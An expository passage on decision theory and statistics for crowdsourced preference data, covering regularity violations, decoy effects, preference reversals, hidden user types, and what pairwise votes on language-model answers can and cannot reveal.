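When people choose from more than two options, every mixture of rankings obeys a rule known as regularity: adding an option never raises another option's share. If set B contains everything in set A, and x is in A, then

P(x chosen from A) ≥ P(x chosen from B).

The proof has two steps:

1. Any ranking that puts x above everything else in B also puts x above everything else in A.
2. The rankings that lead to x being the choice from B are therefore among those that make it the choice from A, so their total share can't be larger.

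The proof requires only that each type be just as common whichever set of options people see, no matter how many types there are or how long they last. As late as 1977, Luce wrote that no experiment had refuted regularity.

### The attraction effect

In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) gave 153 business students choices between products, each described by two figures. One beer cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50, and another cost $2.60 and was rated 70. Some students also saw a third beer, which cost $3.00 and was rated 70. This decoy is clearly worse than the second beer, because it costs more and is no better, but it isn't clearly worse than the first, which is cheaper but of lower quality.

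Only about 2% of choices went to a decoy, but decoys changed how people chose between the other two options. One beer's share rose from 43% to 63% when the list included a decoy that was clearly worse than that beer but not clearly worse than the other. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. Across six kinds of product, the option that the decoy resembled gained 9.2 percentage points on average, with gains ranging from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for television sets. It gained in 18 of 24 comparisons, and each gain violates regularity in the sample.

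The effect was weaker when the same people answered twice. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. The favoured options received 56% of the choices with a decoy and 53% without. Huber and colleagues suspected that many students repeated their earlier answers.

They suggest several explanations. A $3.00 beer widens the range of prices, which may make the 80-cent difference between the other two look smaller. Or people may compare the options in pairs and count the wins, in which case the beer that beats the decoy gets an extra win. In both cases, the decoy changes how people compare the other two beers.

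### Does it happen without numbers?

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) argue in *The Limits of Attraction* that the attraction effect may be confined to options described entirely by numbers. They ran 19 studies in which people could see, taste or otherwise recognise at least one difference between the options, which included fruit, jelly beans and hotel rooms shown in photographs. None showed the effect. In two further experiments, people chose between a safe gamble and a risky one, sometimes with a decoy slightly worse than the risky one. The chance of winning appeared either as a number or as the shaded part of a wheel.

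| Gambles | Chance shown as | Chose the risky gamble, no decoy | Chose it with the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% chance of $197 or 28% chance of $516 | Number | 14% | 28% |
| The same | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| 73% chance of $12 or 28% chance of $33 | Number | 21% | 37% |
| The same | Wheel | 34% | 35% |

Huber, Payne and Puto replied in 2014 that the effect should disappear when, for instance, people already strongly prefer one option, strongly dislike the decoy, or don't notice that it is worse. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* instead distinguishes visual attributes that people perceive as magnitudes, such as the volume of a bottle, from those they don't, such as its colour. But the shaded part of a wheel is also a magnitude, and it produced no effect. *Re-evaluating the Numerical-Perceptual Distinction in the Attraction Effect* (2025) argues that the contrast between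 numerical and perceptual options is superficial.

Two chatbot answers are more like two drinks than two rows of figures, so the attraction effect may well be weak for them. But a mixture of rankings is equally unable to explain a decoy that helps the other option. In one of the 19 studies, 70% of people chose Volvic over Penta water. When Frederick and colleagues added "Duck Fart Spring Water", 52% chose Volvic and 2% chose the new option, so Penta's share rose from 30% to 46%. This was the only significant change in the 19 studies, so it may be a fluke, but it violates regularity as clearly as the beer result did.

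### Choosing and pricing

The options can also stay the same while the form of the answer changes. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets with similar average winnings. One bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the other offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, which involved no real money, 173 students chose a bet from each of six such pairs. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

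| | Higher price for the safer bet | Higher price for the riskier bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the riskier bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

People chose the safer bet 51% of the time but priced it higher only 11.6% of the time. If choices and prices both came from the same mixture of rankings, the two percentages would be equal, even if people drew a new ranking for every answer.

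Random errors don't explain the difference. Lichtenstein and Slovic supposed that a share p of the answers came from a true preference for the safer bet, and that people made errors at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. To match the table, p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295, but it can't exceed 0.25. People didn't seem indifferent either, since they rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong).

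Their explanation is that people price a bet by starting with the amount they could win and then not reducing it enough to account for the odds. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. One participant said that the two tasks gave him "two different perspectives on the problem."

The reversals also occurred with real money, in a much smaller experiment with 14 students. The researchers interviewed 11 of them and pointed out the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing how a money pump could exploit them, and two refused to change anything. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found such reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

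This inconsistency never appears when a method collects only choices. Its absence doesn't show that the choices are the true preferences, and adding ratings or prices to the same data could mix two different rankings.

### Two options are enough

A pairwise vote has no third option and no price, but the two options can still affect how people compare them. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, assume that people notice only the features on which two items differ most. Each item i has a known value Uᵢₖ for each feature k, and each feature has a weight wₖ that is the same in every comparison. The chance that i beats j is

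P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−D), where D = Σ wₖ(Uᵢₖ − Uⱼₖ).

The sum covers only the features that stand out for that pair. In the main version, these are the t features with the largest differences. If t equals the total number of features, the formula becomes an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose people notice one feature at a time (t = 1), every weight is 1, and three answers have these values:

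| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Between a and b, accuracy differs by two points and the other features by one, so people judge on accuracy and a wins 88% of the time. They judge between b and c on clarity and between c and a on brevity, so b beats c and c beats a, each also 88% of the time. The three probabilities add up to 2.64, above the limit of 2 for a mixture of rankings. With weights below about 0.35, each majority would be under two thirds, and a mixture could produce the same cycle.

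Bower and Balzano tested the model on judgements collected by Aaron Kaufman, Gary King and Mayya Komisarchik, who asked people which of two US legislative districts was more compact. In one example, district A beat B 100% of the time, B beat C 67% of the time, and A beat C 70% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, and Bower and Balzano suggest that people noticed the irregular outline of one district in two of the comparisons but not in the third. But a mixture of rankings can also explain these results, because the chances that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A add up to 1.97, which is below the limit of 2. Of 48 such triples, 17 violated strong stochastic transitivity, three violated the moderate version and none violated the weak one. Any triple that satisfies the moderate version fits a mixture, so at least 45 of the 48 do.

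Better evidence comes from 20 pairs of districts that people judged both as separate pairs and within longer rankings. For four of these pairs, the majority favoured one district when people compared only those two, but favoured the other when people ranked more districts. A mixture would give the same percentages both ways, apart from sampling error.

The model also predicted the longer rankings from the pairwise judgements, and did better than a Bradley–Terry model with the same features on six of seven sets. But a small neural network that gave each district a fixed score closed more than half of the gap between the two models on four of those six sets, so part of the improvement may have come from something other than context. A second test asked people which of two shoes looked more open, pointy, sporty or comfortable, and there the salient-features model did no better than Bradley–Terry.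 Neither test asked people what they preferred.

### If the type may depend on the question

The obvious fix is to let the type depend on the question. If x beats y in 70% of votes, we can assume that 70% of the votes on this pair come from types that rank x above y, then choose a new percentage for the next pair. Every vote then comes from a strict ranking, and the model fits the observed percentages exactly.

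This version can reproduce any combination of percentages, whereas an ordinary mixture of rankings rules out most combinations when there are five options. Knowing 189 of the 190 percentages for 20 models would therefore not help someone predict the last one. It can also account for prices and for decoys, since the list of three beers can have its own types. This also makes the consistency assumption true of everybody, because no answers could contradict it.

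### Sen's apple and Broome's traveller

Philosophers and economists have met the same problem in debates about rational choice. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen describes a dinner guest who would like an apple. If the fruit basket holds only one, the guest politely takes nothing, but if a second is added, the guest takes the first. This violates regularity but isn't irrational. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would go home if offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the longer menu reveals something about the host. Sen concludes that we can't tell whether a set of choices is consistent without knowing what the person is trying to do.

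A fixed ranking can explain the guest's behaviour if we describe the options more fully, so that taking the last apple is a different option from taking one of two. John Broome examines how far this approach can go in *Weighing Goods* (1991), using the example of a man called Maurice. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to climbing mountains, because mountains frighten him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers climbing to staying at home, because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle unless staying at home after turning down the mountains counts as a different option from staying at home after turning down Rome.

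Broome points out that anybody accused of intransitive preferences could make the same defence, and transitivity would then rule out nothing. Like Gustafsson, he therefore counts two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's defence succeeds only if it is reasonable to care about cowardice of this kind.

For elicitation, this limit would allow a type to include the task, since a user can reasonably want different things from code and from a letter. It would exclude the side of the screen on which an answer appears, and presumably decoys too, because a worse beer on the list is no reason to want a better one more, unless the buyer learns something from the list. Salient features are harder to classify. Bower and Balzano treat the ranking that uses every feature as the true one, so they count a judgement based on only a few features as a distortion.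 Somebody who thinks a striking difference deserves extra weight might disagree. The votes can't settle this, because the limit depends on which reasons are good.

### Limits that data can test

Another possible limit is to require that the user's type be fixed before the system draws the pair. Regularity and the triangle inequality then apply again. Drawing pairs without regard to the user, as Arena does, helps meet this requirement, but a pair can still change what people pay attention to once they see it. The requirement is therefore partly an assumption about psychology, and a large enough violation of the triangle inequality would refute it.

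Limiting the number of types does not work by itself. Suppose there are only two, one that ranks all the models alphabetically and one that ranks them in reverse. They disagree on every pair, so they can reproduce any percentages if their shares may vary from pair to pair. For example, suppose a is chosen over b, b over c, and c over a, each 70% of the time. The two types produce this cycle if the alphabetical type answers 70% of the questions about a and b, 70% of those about b and c, and 30% of those about c and a.

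Assuming two types of user is very restrictive if their shares have to stay fixed. With shares of 60% and 40%, the chance that one model beats another must be 0%, 40%, 60% or 100%. The assumption is less restrictive the more freely the shares can vary with the question.

### Models with restricted dependence

In the salient-features model, the features that count depend on which two items are compared, but each feature's weight is the same in every comparison. With 100 items and ten features, ten weights determine the choice probabilities for all 4,950 pairs, provided the features and the rule for selecting among them are known in advance. The model can also predict comparisons with new items. If the rule could pick any features for any pair, the model would lose much of this predictive power.

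Arjun Seshadri, Alexander Peysakhovich and Johan Ugander proposed a model in 2019 that doesn't need known features. Each option's score in a set is the sum of separate effects from the other options present. When only two options are offered, these effects can match any percentages, so the unrestricted version has the same fault as question-dependent types. To avoid this, they calculate each effect from a few numbers attached to each option. With 20 options and four numbers per option, the model has only 80 numbers to fit the percentages for all 190 pairs.

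Li, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking*, take a different approach, which gives up completeness but keeps transitivity. Their model, from June 2026, works as follows:

1. Every option has several hidden scores, and one option is above another only if it is higher on all of them. If the scores disagree, the two options have no order.
2. Each person or group has its own partial order of this kind, and a shared partial order links the groups.
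3. When people see a set of options, they keep the relations among those options and ignore the rest.
4. In the simplest version, they answer with a complete ranking drawn at random from all those that respect these relations. Other versions add errors.

This is enough to produce an attraction effect. Suppose b is above d, and a has no order with either. When only a and b are offered, people choose each half of the time. If d is added, three rankings keep b above d: a, b, d; b, a, d; and b, d, a. Option b comes first in two of them, so its share rises from 50% to 67%, although nobody ever chooses d. With three such decoys, each below the last, b's share would be 80%. In this model, a decoy that is worse only than b lowers a's share, so a rise in a's share, as with the bottled water, would count against the model.

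When the questions only compare pairs, the simplest version behaves much like a mixture of rankings. With five or fewer options, any partial order can be formed from two complete rankings by keeping only the comparisons on which they agree. If half the people hold each ranking, every undecided pair splits evenly, just as in the partial-order model. With six options this can fail. A single partial order produces exactly the percentages in the earlier example with options a, b, c, x, y and z, which satisfy every triangle inequality but fit no mixture of rankings.

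Li and colleagues tested the partial-order model on data from 46 listeners, who each made 30 comparisons among 12 short sounds. About 80% of the listeners gave answers that contained a cycle. By a standard estimate, the model's predictive error was 1,594, compared with 2,047 for a mixture of Plackett–Luce models (which extend Bradley–Terry to whole rankings) and 3,182 for a mixture of Mallows models. Several groups of listeners seemed to have a broad top layer of sounds in no clear order, and a few sounds they clearly liked less.

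This is good evidence that a strict ranking was too much to assume for these listeners. Every question compared exactly two sounds, so the result isn't evidence that adding an option changes preferences. The cycles could come from people guessing between sounds they couldn't order.

In another test, 111 people in Ghana ranked small sets drawn from 13 varieties of sweet potato. The partial-order model again had the lowest estimated error. Li and colleagues call this surprising, because the model is complex and the estimated orders were almost complete rankings. A direct test of context dependence would compare how often people choose a over b with and without a third option.

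## Whether hidden types can be recovered from the answers

Even if each user has a hidden type that doesn't depend on the question, votes are the only way to learn about it, and some facts about the types can't be learned even from unlimited votes. Statisticians say that data identify a quantity if an unlimited amount of that kind of data would determine it. Adding users often doesn't help identify hidden types. The number of answers each user gives and the number of options those answers cover matter more.

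### One vote from each user

Much of the research on this question gives each type a utility for every option, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the type values it. A user chooses a over b with probability

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(uₐ − u_b)).

This is the mixture of Bradley–Terry models described earlier, with a number β that sets how closely answers follow utilities. A natural goal is to rank the options by their average utility over all users.

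Let β be 5, and suppose three quarters of users prefer a by 0.2 while one quarter prefer b by 1. The first group chooses a 73.1% of the time and the second 0.7% of the time, so a wins 55% of the votes, even though b's average utility is higher by 0.1. If everybody instead prefers a by 0.04, option a still wins 55% of the votes but now has the higher average utility. If each user votes once, the two populations produce the same data, so no method can rank a and b correctly in both.

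Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, trace the problem to the formula's nonlinearity. A utility difference of 0.2 moves the chance of choosing *a* 23 percentage points away from 50%. A difference five times as large moves it only 49 points, so mild preferences have a disproportionately large effect on the percentages. If the chance of a vote rose linearly with utility, one vote per user would be enough, because the vote counts would be proportional to average utility.

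They also work out how much utility a voting rule can lose. With β at 5, suppose about a fifth of users value option a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Every pair then splits evenly. Option a has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but the votes give no clue which option is a. A voting rule can only guess, and with many options it will nearly always guess wrong. If the 0.1 shrinks towards zero and the minority shrinks with it to keep the votes even, the ratio between the averages approaches

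(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.5 for β = 5. Given enough votes, a rule called maximal lotteries, which picks the winner at random with calculated probabilities, never does worse than this. For the Borda count, which a Bradley–Terry leaderboard follows, Gölz and colleagues can guarantee only the square of that ratio, about 6.4. Single votes therefore limit the possible loss, though they don't reveal the best option.

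*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that anonymous votes can't reveal the ranking by average utility under any continuous formula linking utilities to choices, not just the Bradley–Terry curve, as long as there are at least two types and two options. Choosing a different goal, such as the utility of the worst-off type, would not help, because comparisons reveal only differences in utility. Adding a constant to one type's utilities therefore has no observable effect. Shirali and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages of the types' utilities give an order that doesn't depend on such constants.

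### When one set of scores fits the mixture

A Bradley–Terry model fits the 55% in the first example perfectly, with a score difference of 0.2 in favour of a. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the scores are average utilities, or that all users have the same type.

With more options, the fit may fail. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that scores exist if and only if each option can be given a positive number h so that, in every pair, the ratio of a's wins to b's wins is h(a)/h(b). The score is then the logarithm of h. Such numbers always exist if the winning and losing answers to a prompt are drawn independently, for instance from a good language model and a bad one. They may not exist if somebody writes the winning answer by editing the losing one.

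If no scores fit the true percentages, the usual fitting method converges to the closest Bradley–Terry model. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far apart two sets of probabilities are, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues, increasing the data from 128 to 131,072 comparisons brought the scores steadily nearer to this closest model. The predicted percentages were still off by 6.6 points on average, compared with 2.8 points for data that followed a Bradley–Terry model.

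Because of the weighting, the ranking can depend on which pairs users see. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types value three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and at 3, 9 and 4. (These utilities aren't limited to the range from 0 to 1, and β is 1.) The second answer has the highest average, 5, and beats the first with 50.2% of the votes. Against the third answer, the first gets 57.5% of the votes and the second gets 52.0%. The fitted scores put the second answer above the first if the third makes up 2% of the answers shown, but below it if the third makes up 4%. Shirali and colleagues also estimated utilities for political groups from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, and found that a different choice of pairs could change the fitted ranking for 306 of the questions.

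### A second answer from the same user

Knowing that two answers came from the same user rules out some populations. The table shows what happens if every user compares a with b twice, the two answers are independent, and β is 5.

| Population | a twice | b twice | One each | Higher average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 prefer a by 0.2, 1/4 prefer b by 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% | b, by 0.10 |
| Everybody prefers a by 0.04 | 30% | 20% | 50% | a, by 0.04 |
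| 1/3 prefer a by 1, 2/3 prefer b by 0.14 | 40% | 30% | 30% | a, by 0.24 |

The second population now looks different from the first, but the third doesn't. A third answer from each user would separate the first and third populations, since 29% of users in the first would choose *a* all three times, compared with 35% in the third. Other pairs of populations give the same distribution of answers over three questions and differ only when a fourth is added.

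Shirali and colleagues use linked answers to estimate how much utility differences vary between types, and correct the fitted scores for that variation. In their simulations, this approximate correction brought results closer to the average-utility ranking. The first and third populations have the same vote shares and the same variation in choice probabilities, so no correction based on two answers can rank a and b correctly in both.

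If the types are already known, an exact method has a panel with one user of each type vote on each pair, and keeps only the unanimous panels. If the first population is treated as four equally common types, three of which prefer a by 0.2, only 2.2% of panels are unanimous, but b wins 88% of those. Among unanimous panels, the odds of a over b are the product of the four types' odds, e⁻². Taking the logarithm and dividing by four types and by β gives −0.1, which is exactly the difference in average utility.

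The method discards nearly 98% of the panels. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, this loss is unavoidable for any method that trains a language model directly on the panels' votes and reliably converges to the right result. Estimating each type's utilities separately and averaging them avoids the loss, but both approaches require knowing which users belong to which type.

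### Choosing one of three

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, want to recover the types themselves. They assume that a user's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and the answer, such as the answer's length or relevance, and that each user has their own weights. If half of the users have weights w and the other half have the opposite weights, −w, every pair splits evenly whatever w is, so single votes on pairs can't show how strongly the two halves disagree.

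A choice among three options can reveal hidden types even when pairwise comparisons can't. Suppose length is the only feature and takes the values −1, 0 and 1 for a short, a medium and a long answer. Half of the users like length and half dislike it, with weights w and −w, so every pair of answers splits 50–50 whatever the value of w. If w is 0, a third of users choose the medium answer when offered all three. That share falls to 24% when w is 1 and 12% when w is 2, because users with stronger tastes choose the short or long answer more often.

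Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem that Jeremy Fox and other economists published in 2012. If each user names a favourite among three options just once, unlimited users are enough to determine the whole distribution of weights. The theorem needs several conditions:

- Choices follow the extension of the Bradley–Terry formula to three options.
- The features vary in every direction around zero.
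- Very large weights are rare enough.
- Users' weights are unrelated to the options they see.

The last condition is reasonable when a company assigns prompts to paid annotators at random. On Arena, people write their own prompts, so a prompt may well be related to its author's tastes.

Under these assumptions, pairwise comparisons reveal more than the example of opposite weights suggests. When two answers barely differ, the Bradley–Terry curve is almost straight, so the vote share reveals the average weight but not how much users differ. Such votes split close to 50–50, so it takes a great many of them to measure the gap from an even split.

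Many varied pairwise answers from one user would also identify that user's weights. The user would need to answer at least as many different comparisons as there are features, and answer each often enough to show how likely they are to choose each option. Chidambaram and colleagues consider this unrealistic for language models, where the number of features is very large.

### Sorting users into types

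To estimate types from real data, Chidambaram and colleagues use expectation–maximization, a standard algorithm for data with missing labels. They combine it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without first building a separate scoring model. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a number of types, K, and make K copies of a language model, one for each type. Start by assuming that the types are equally common.
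2. For each user, calculate the probability of belonging to each type. This is proportional to the type's current share multiplied by the probability that its model assigns to each of the user's answers.
3. Set each type's new share to the average of these probabilities over all users.
4. Retrain each copy on everybody's answers, giving each answer a weight equal to the probability that its author belongs to that type.
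5. Repeat from the second step.

The second step depends heavily on the number of answers from each user. In the first population, if the algorithm already knows both types, a user who chooses b once has a 55% probability of belonging to the quarter who strongly prefer b. The probability rises to 82% after two choices of b and 94% after three. This calculation multiplies the probabilities of the separate answers, which is valid only if the user has the same type for all of them.

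Chidambaram and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated users with three personalities, two of which had exactly opposite tastes. Each user gave one answer. The table shows how often the best-matching model predicted new choices correctly.

| Training data | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One choice among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
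| True types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Having users choose among three options improved the results for the opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but they were still far from those with known types. Part of the gain may come from each answer giving more information, since the user rejects two options instead of one. In a second test, simulated users from four countries answered 32 survey questions each. Accuracy averaged 73.5%, hardly better than the 73.0% from a single model for all users, although even known types gave only 74.0%.

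The algorithm can also settle on a poor solution if it starts from a bad guess, and Shirali and colleagues note that it isn't guaranteed to find the types. The theorem about three options doesn't remove this risk, because it only establishes that the data contain enough information to identify the types.

### Favourites that small questions can't reveal

The theorem also relies heavily on its assumptions about features. In *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz (2024) make no such assumptions and allow any mixture of rankings. They ask what can be learned if each user ranks only some of the options. Their construction gives the following two populations for four options.

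| Share of users | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | a, b, c, d | b, a, c, d |
| 12.5% | a, b, d, c | b, a, d, c |
| 25% | c, b, a, d | c, a, b, d |
| 25% | d, b, a, c | d, a, b, c |
| 12.5% | c, d, a, b | c, d, b, a |
| 12.5% | d, c, a, b | d, c, b, a |

In the first population, a quarter of users rank a first and nobody ranks b first. In the second, it is the other way round. But if each user ranks only three of the options, every order of those three is exactly as common in one population as in the other.

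Halpern and colleagues combine relabelled copies of such populations to prove a general result about plurality, the rule that elects the option with the most first places. Suppose there are m options and we have exact data on how the population ranks every set of m − 1 of them. In the worst case, no method can use this data to find the plurality winner with a probability above 1/m, which is no better than guessing. The same limit applies to the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places.

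Some rules that award points for each position can still be computed, and Halpern and colleagues work out exactly which ones for questions of each size. Pairs are enough for the Borda count, where each place is worth one point more than the next. Rankings of three options out of four reveal somewhat more, including the share of users who put an option either first or last. In the example, that share is 25% for a in both populations. All of these users put a first in the first population and last in the second, so these rankings don't show whether a is their favorite or least favorite option.

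The limit applies to the number of options each person compares, regardless of how many people take part. A knockout tournament among all the options avoids the limit, but only if all of the user's answers follow a single ranking.

### Asking the same question again

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, return to average utility and consider repeating a question. In their setup, each context is one user doing one task. The method picks two models in each context and asks the user to compare them d times. Utilities can vary arbitrarily between contexts, but β is known. Aiyer and Shao ask how large d must be to rank the models correctly, given as many contexts as necessary, when the smallest gap between two models' average utilities is Δ.

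A naive method estimates the utility difference in each context from the share of wins, limits the estimate to the range from −1 to 1, and averages over contexts. Averaging cancels random errors but not errors in the same direction. If the true difference is 1, the estimate can be too low but never too high, and on average it falls short by an amount of order 1/√d, where d is the number of repetitions. Aiyer and Shao give an example in which slightly more than a third of users prefer one model by 1 and the rest prefer the other by 0.5. The first model has a slightly higher average utility, but the method ranks it second because of the shortfall, and adding users makes it return the wrong order more consistently. The shortfall has to be smaller than the gap Δ, so d must be of order 1/Δ², which means that a gap ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many repetitions.

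A better method uses the fact that the log-odds of a win, which equal β times the utility difference, can be written as an infinite sum:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = (p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …

Here p is the chance that a wins one comparison, so p³ is the chance that it wins three in a row. With d independent answers, the first d terms can be estimated without bias. If a wins W of the d comparisons, the estimate of the log-odds is H(W) − H(d − W), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and H(0) = 0. For ten wins out of ten, this gives 2.9, while the usual formula gives infinity.

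The only bias comes from the missing terms, which shrink exponentially as d grows, so d of order log(1/Δ) is enough to bring it below Δ. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this order. The chance of any particular sequence of d answers is a polynomial in p of degree at most d, so two populations with the same averages of p, p², ..., p^d produce the same distribution of answers. The log-odds are not a polynomial in p, so these populations can still differ in average utility, as the first and third populations in the earlier table do for d = 2. The largest such difference shrinks no faster than exponentially with d.

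The number of repetitions needed grows slowly as the gap shrinks, but it can be large from the start. By the formula, with β at 1, 21 repetitions are enough for a gap of 0.1 and 28 for a gap of 0.01. With β at 5, the numbers are 1,262 and 1,605, because when users nearly always choose the option they prefer, it takes many repetitions to tell a strong preference from a very strong one. These figures are enough even for the worst populations, and many populations need fewer. For the population in which b is better by 0.1, the improved method ranks b first from twelve repetitions on, and even the naive method does so with ten.

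Aiyer and Shao also reduce the average number of questions by choosing the number of repetitions at random in each context. The chance of asking at least k times is ρ^(k−1)/k, where ρ is slightly below 1. Dividing the kth term of the sum by this chance gives more weight to the terms that are rarely reached, which keeps the sum correct on average. With β at 5 and ρ at 0.995, half of the contexts need only one answer, about a tenth need ten or more, and the average number of answers is at most 5.3. This average doesn't grow as Δ shrinks, but the longest series do, and the number of contexts grows in proportion to 1/Δ².

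In the simulations, some of which used utilities estimated from Arena votes, the naive method needed far more repetitions for difficult populations, while the improved methods were hardly affected. The randomized method averaged between 1 and 2.24 questions per context in a test with ever smaller gaps.

### Whether repeated answers are independent

All these results assume that each repetition is an independent draw from the same probability. A user who satisfies the consistency assumption would give the same answer every time, so repeating the question would add no information. The method measures the strength of a preference by how often users contradict themselves, so it requires them to be inconsistent in exactly the way the formula describes.

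People may also repeat an answer because they remember giving it. If every user in the first population repeated their first answer, the improved method would rank a above b however many answers it collected from each user. Gölz and colleagues allow for this in their own model, where a user's answers to the same question may be perfectly correlated.

Partial memory is harder to notice. Suppose everybody prefers a by 0.04, but when asked again, users copy their first answer 40% of the time and otherwise decide afresh. Then 40% choose a twice, 30% choose b twice and 30% choose each once, the same percentages as in the population where a quarter of users strongly prefer b. An analyst who assumes that a user's two answers are independent would mistake memory for strong tastes.

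The experiments described earlier give some reason to doubt that repeated answers are independent. In Clithero's snack study, 26 of 31 people never changed either of two answers over ten repetitions. If the repetitions were independent, a typical participant must have chosen their preferred snack about 99% of the time. With β at 5, that would require a utility difference of about 0.95, close to the maximum. Some people do feel that strongly about snacks, but memory or habit could explain the figures just as well. Leaving more time between repetitions weakens memory, but it also gives preferences time to change, which Birnbaum suspected had happened with Regenwetter's students.

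A site could instead run the same prompt again and show new replies from the same two models. Users couldn't then repeat an earlier vote by recognising the text, so independence is more plausible. But the votes would vary because the replies vary, so even a user with a perfectly consistent ranking of texts would vote for each model some of the time. The share of wins would give the difference in average utility only if the quality of the replies happened to vary in a way that matched the Bradley–Terry formula.

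### Finer types, fewer answers

Repeated questions also have to be about the same task. Suppose a user prefers a by 0.2 on three quarters of tasks and b by 1 on the rest, and gets a new task with every question. With β at 5, the user votes for a 55% of the time. Even after a million answers, the user would appear to prefer a slightly, although b is worth more to them on average. Treating each task as a separate type removes the error.

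It also divides the answers among several rankings. Suppose a user gives 24 answers without mistakes. If the user has a single ranking, 24 answers are enough to sort nine models by insertion. If the user has a separate ranking for each of three tasks, eight answers per task are enough to sort five models. If the user has a separate ranking for each of twelve prompts, two answers per prompt are enough to find the best of three models. Most Arena users give far fewer than 24 answers.

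Extra users can't make up for this unless their types have something in common. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that every user belongs to one of K types. For their identification result, they also assume that utilities are weighted sums of known features. Such assumptions let a method combine answers from different people. They are needed most when there are only one or two answers per type, but they are hard to check with so few answers.

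## What crowdsourced preference data show

Researchers have nonetheless looked for consistency, or the lack of it, in people's votes and ratings on the outputs of language models. Their results bear on three claims:

- One score for all: a single set of Bradley–Terry scores describes everybody's votes.
- One ranking per person: each person answers every question from the same ranking.
- Fixed rankings per type: anyone who knew the person and the task could predict every answer.

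There is good evidence against the first claim. The other two are harder to test because of the way platforms collect votes.

### Few votes, and new texts for each

Arena users cast fewer than three votes each on average, a figure Aiyer and Shao also cite, and that is almost never enough to test whether a user is consistent. If a user votes three times on pairs drawn at random from 20 models, there is a 1.6% chance that two of the votes cover the same pair and a 0.1% chance that the votes cover all three pairings of the same three models. In all other cases, some ranking fits the votes whatever the user answers.

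The replies being compared also change from vote to vote. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed 128,317 English-language Arena votes from 2024 and 2025, in which every prompt received one vote. Even if a user repeated a prompt, the models would write new replies. To measure how much these replies vary, Fradkin and colleagues had nine models answer each of 497 prompts five times, and scored the replies with a statistical model of users' tastes. For a user with average tastes, the value of one model's replies to one prompt had a standard deviation of 0.56 on the Bradley–Terry scale. The models' relative strengths on particular prompts varied about as much, with a standard deviation of 0.54.

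If one model's replies to a prompt are better by 0.54 on average, and the values follow a normal distribution, the other model still writes the better reply about a quarter of the time. A user who ranks replies with perfect consistency would then seem to change their mind about which model they prefer.

This makes it hard to define a persistent type for Arena users. A type that describes only the person lasts across votes but doesn't determine them, and adding the prompt and both replies may solve that but limits the type to a single vote. A type for one person doing one kind of task might last across votes and still determine them, but checking this would take many votes from the same person on the same kind of task.

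### Cycles in the pooled votes

Pooled votes can at least test whether one set of scores fits everybody. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, expects it to fail because people have limited attention. In Xing's model, the log-odds that a person chooses a over b are

η + β(Rₐ − R_b),

where Rₐ and R_b are the values the person would give the two answers after considering everything relevant. The number β, which can't be negative, measures how much of the difference the person notices. The number η is a default, such as a liking for a familiar format. If β is the same for every pair and η is zero, this is a Bradley–Terry model. If β varies, an even split of votes can have two causes: the answers may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that voters rarely notice, for instance because the other contains a subtle error.

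In one of Xing's examples, answers a, b and c have values of 2, 1 and 0. Voters easily notice the difference between b and c, but mostly miss the differences between a and the other two. For instance, a could beat b and c 60% of the time each, while b beats c 88% of the time. The majority then favours the better answer in every pair. But b's large margin over c raises its Bradley–Terry score above a's, so the fitted model predicts that a beats b only 47% of the time.

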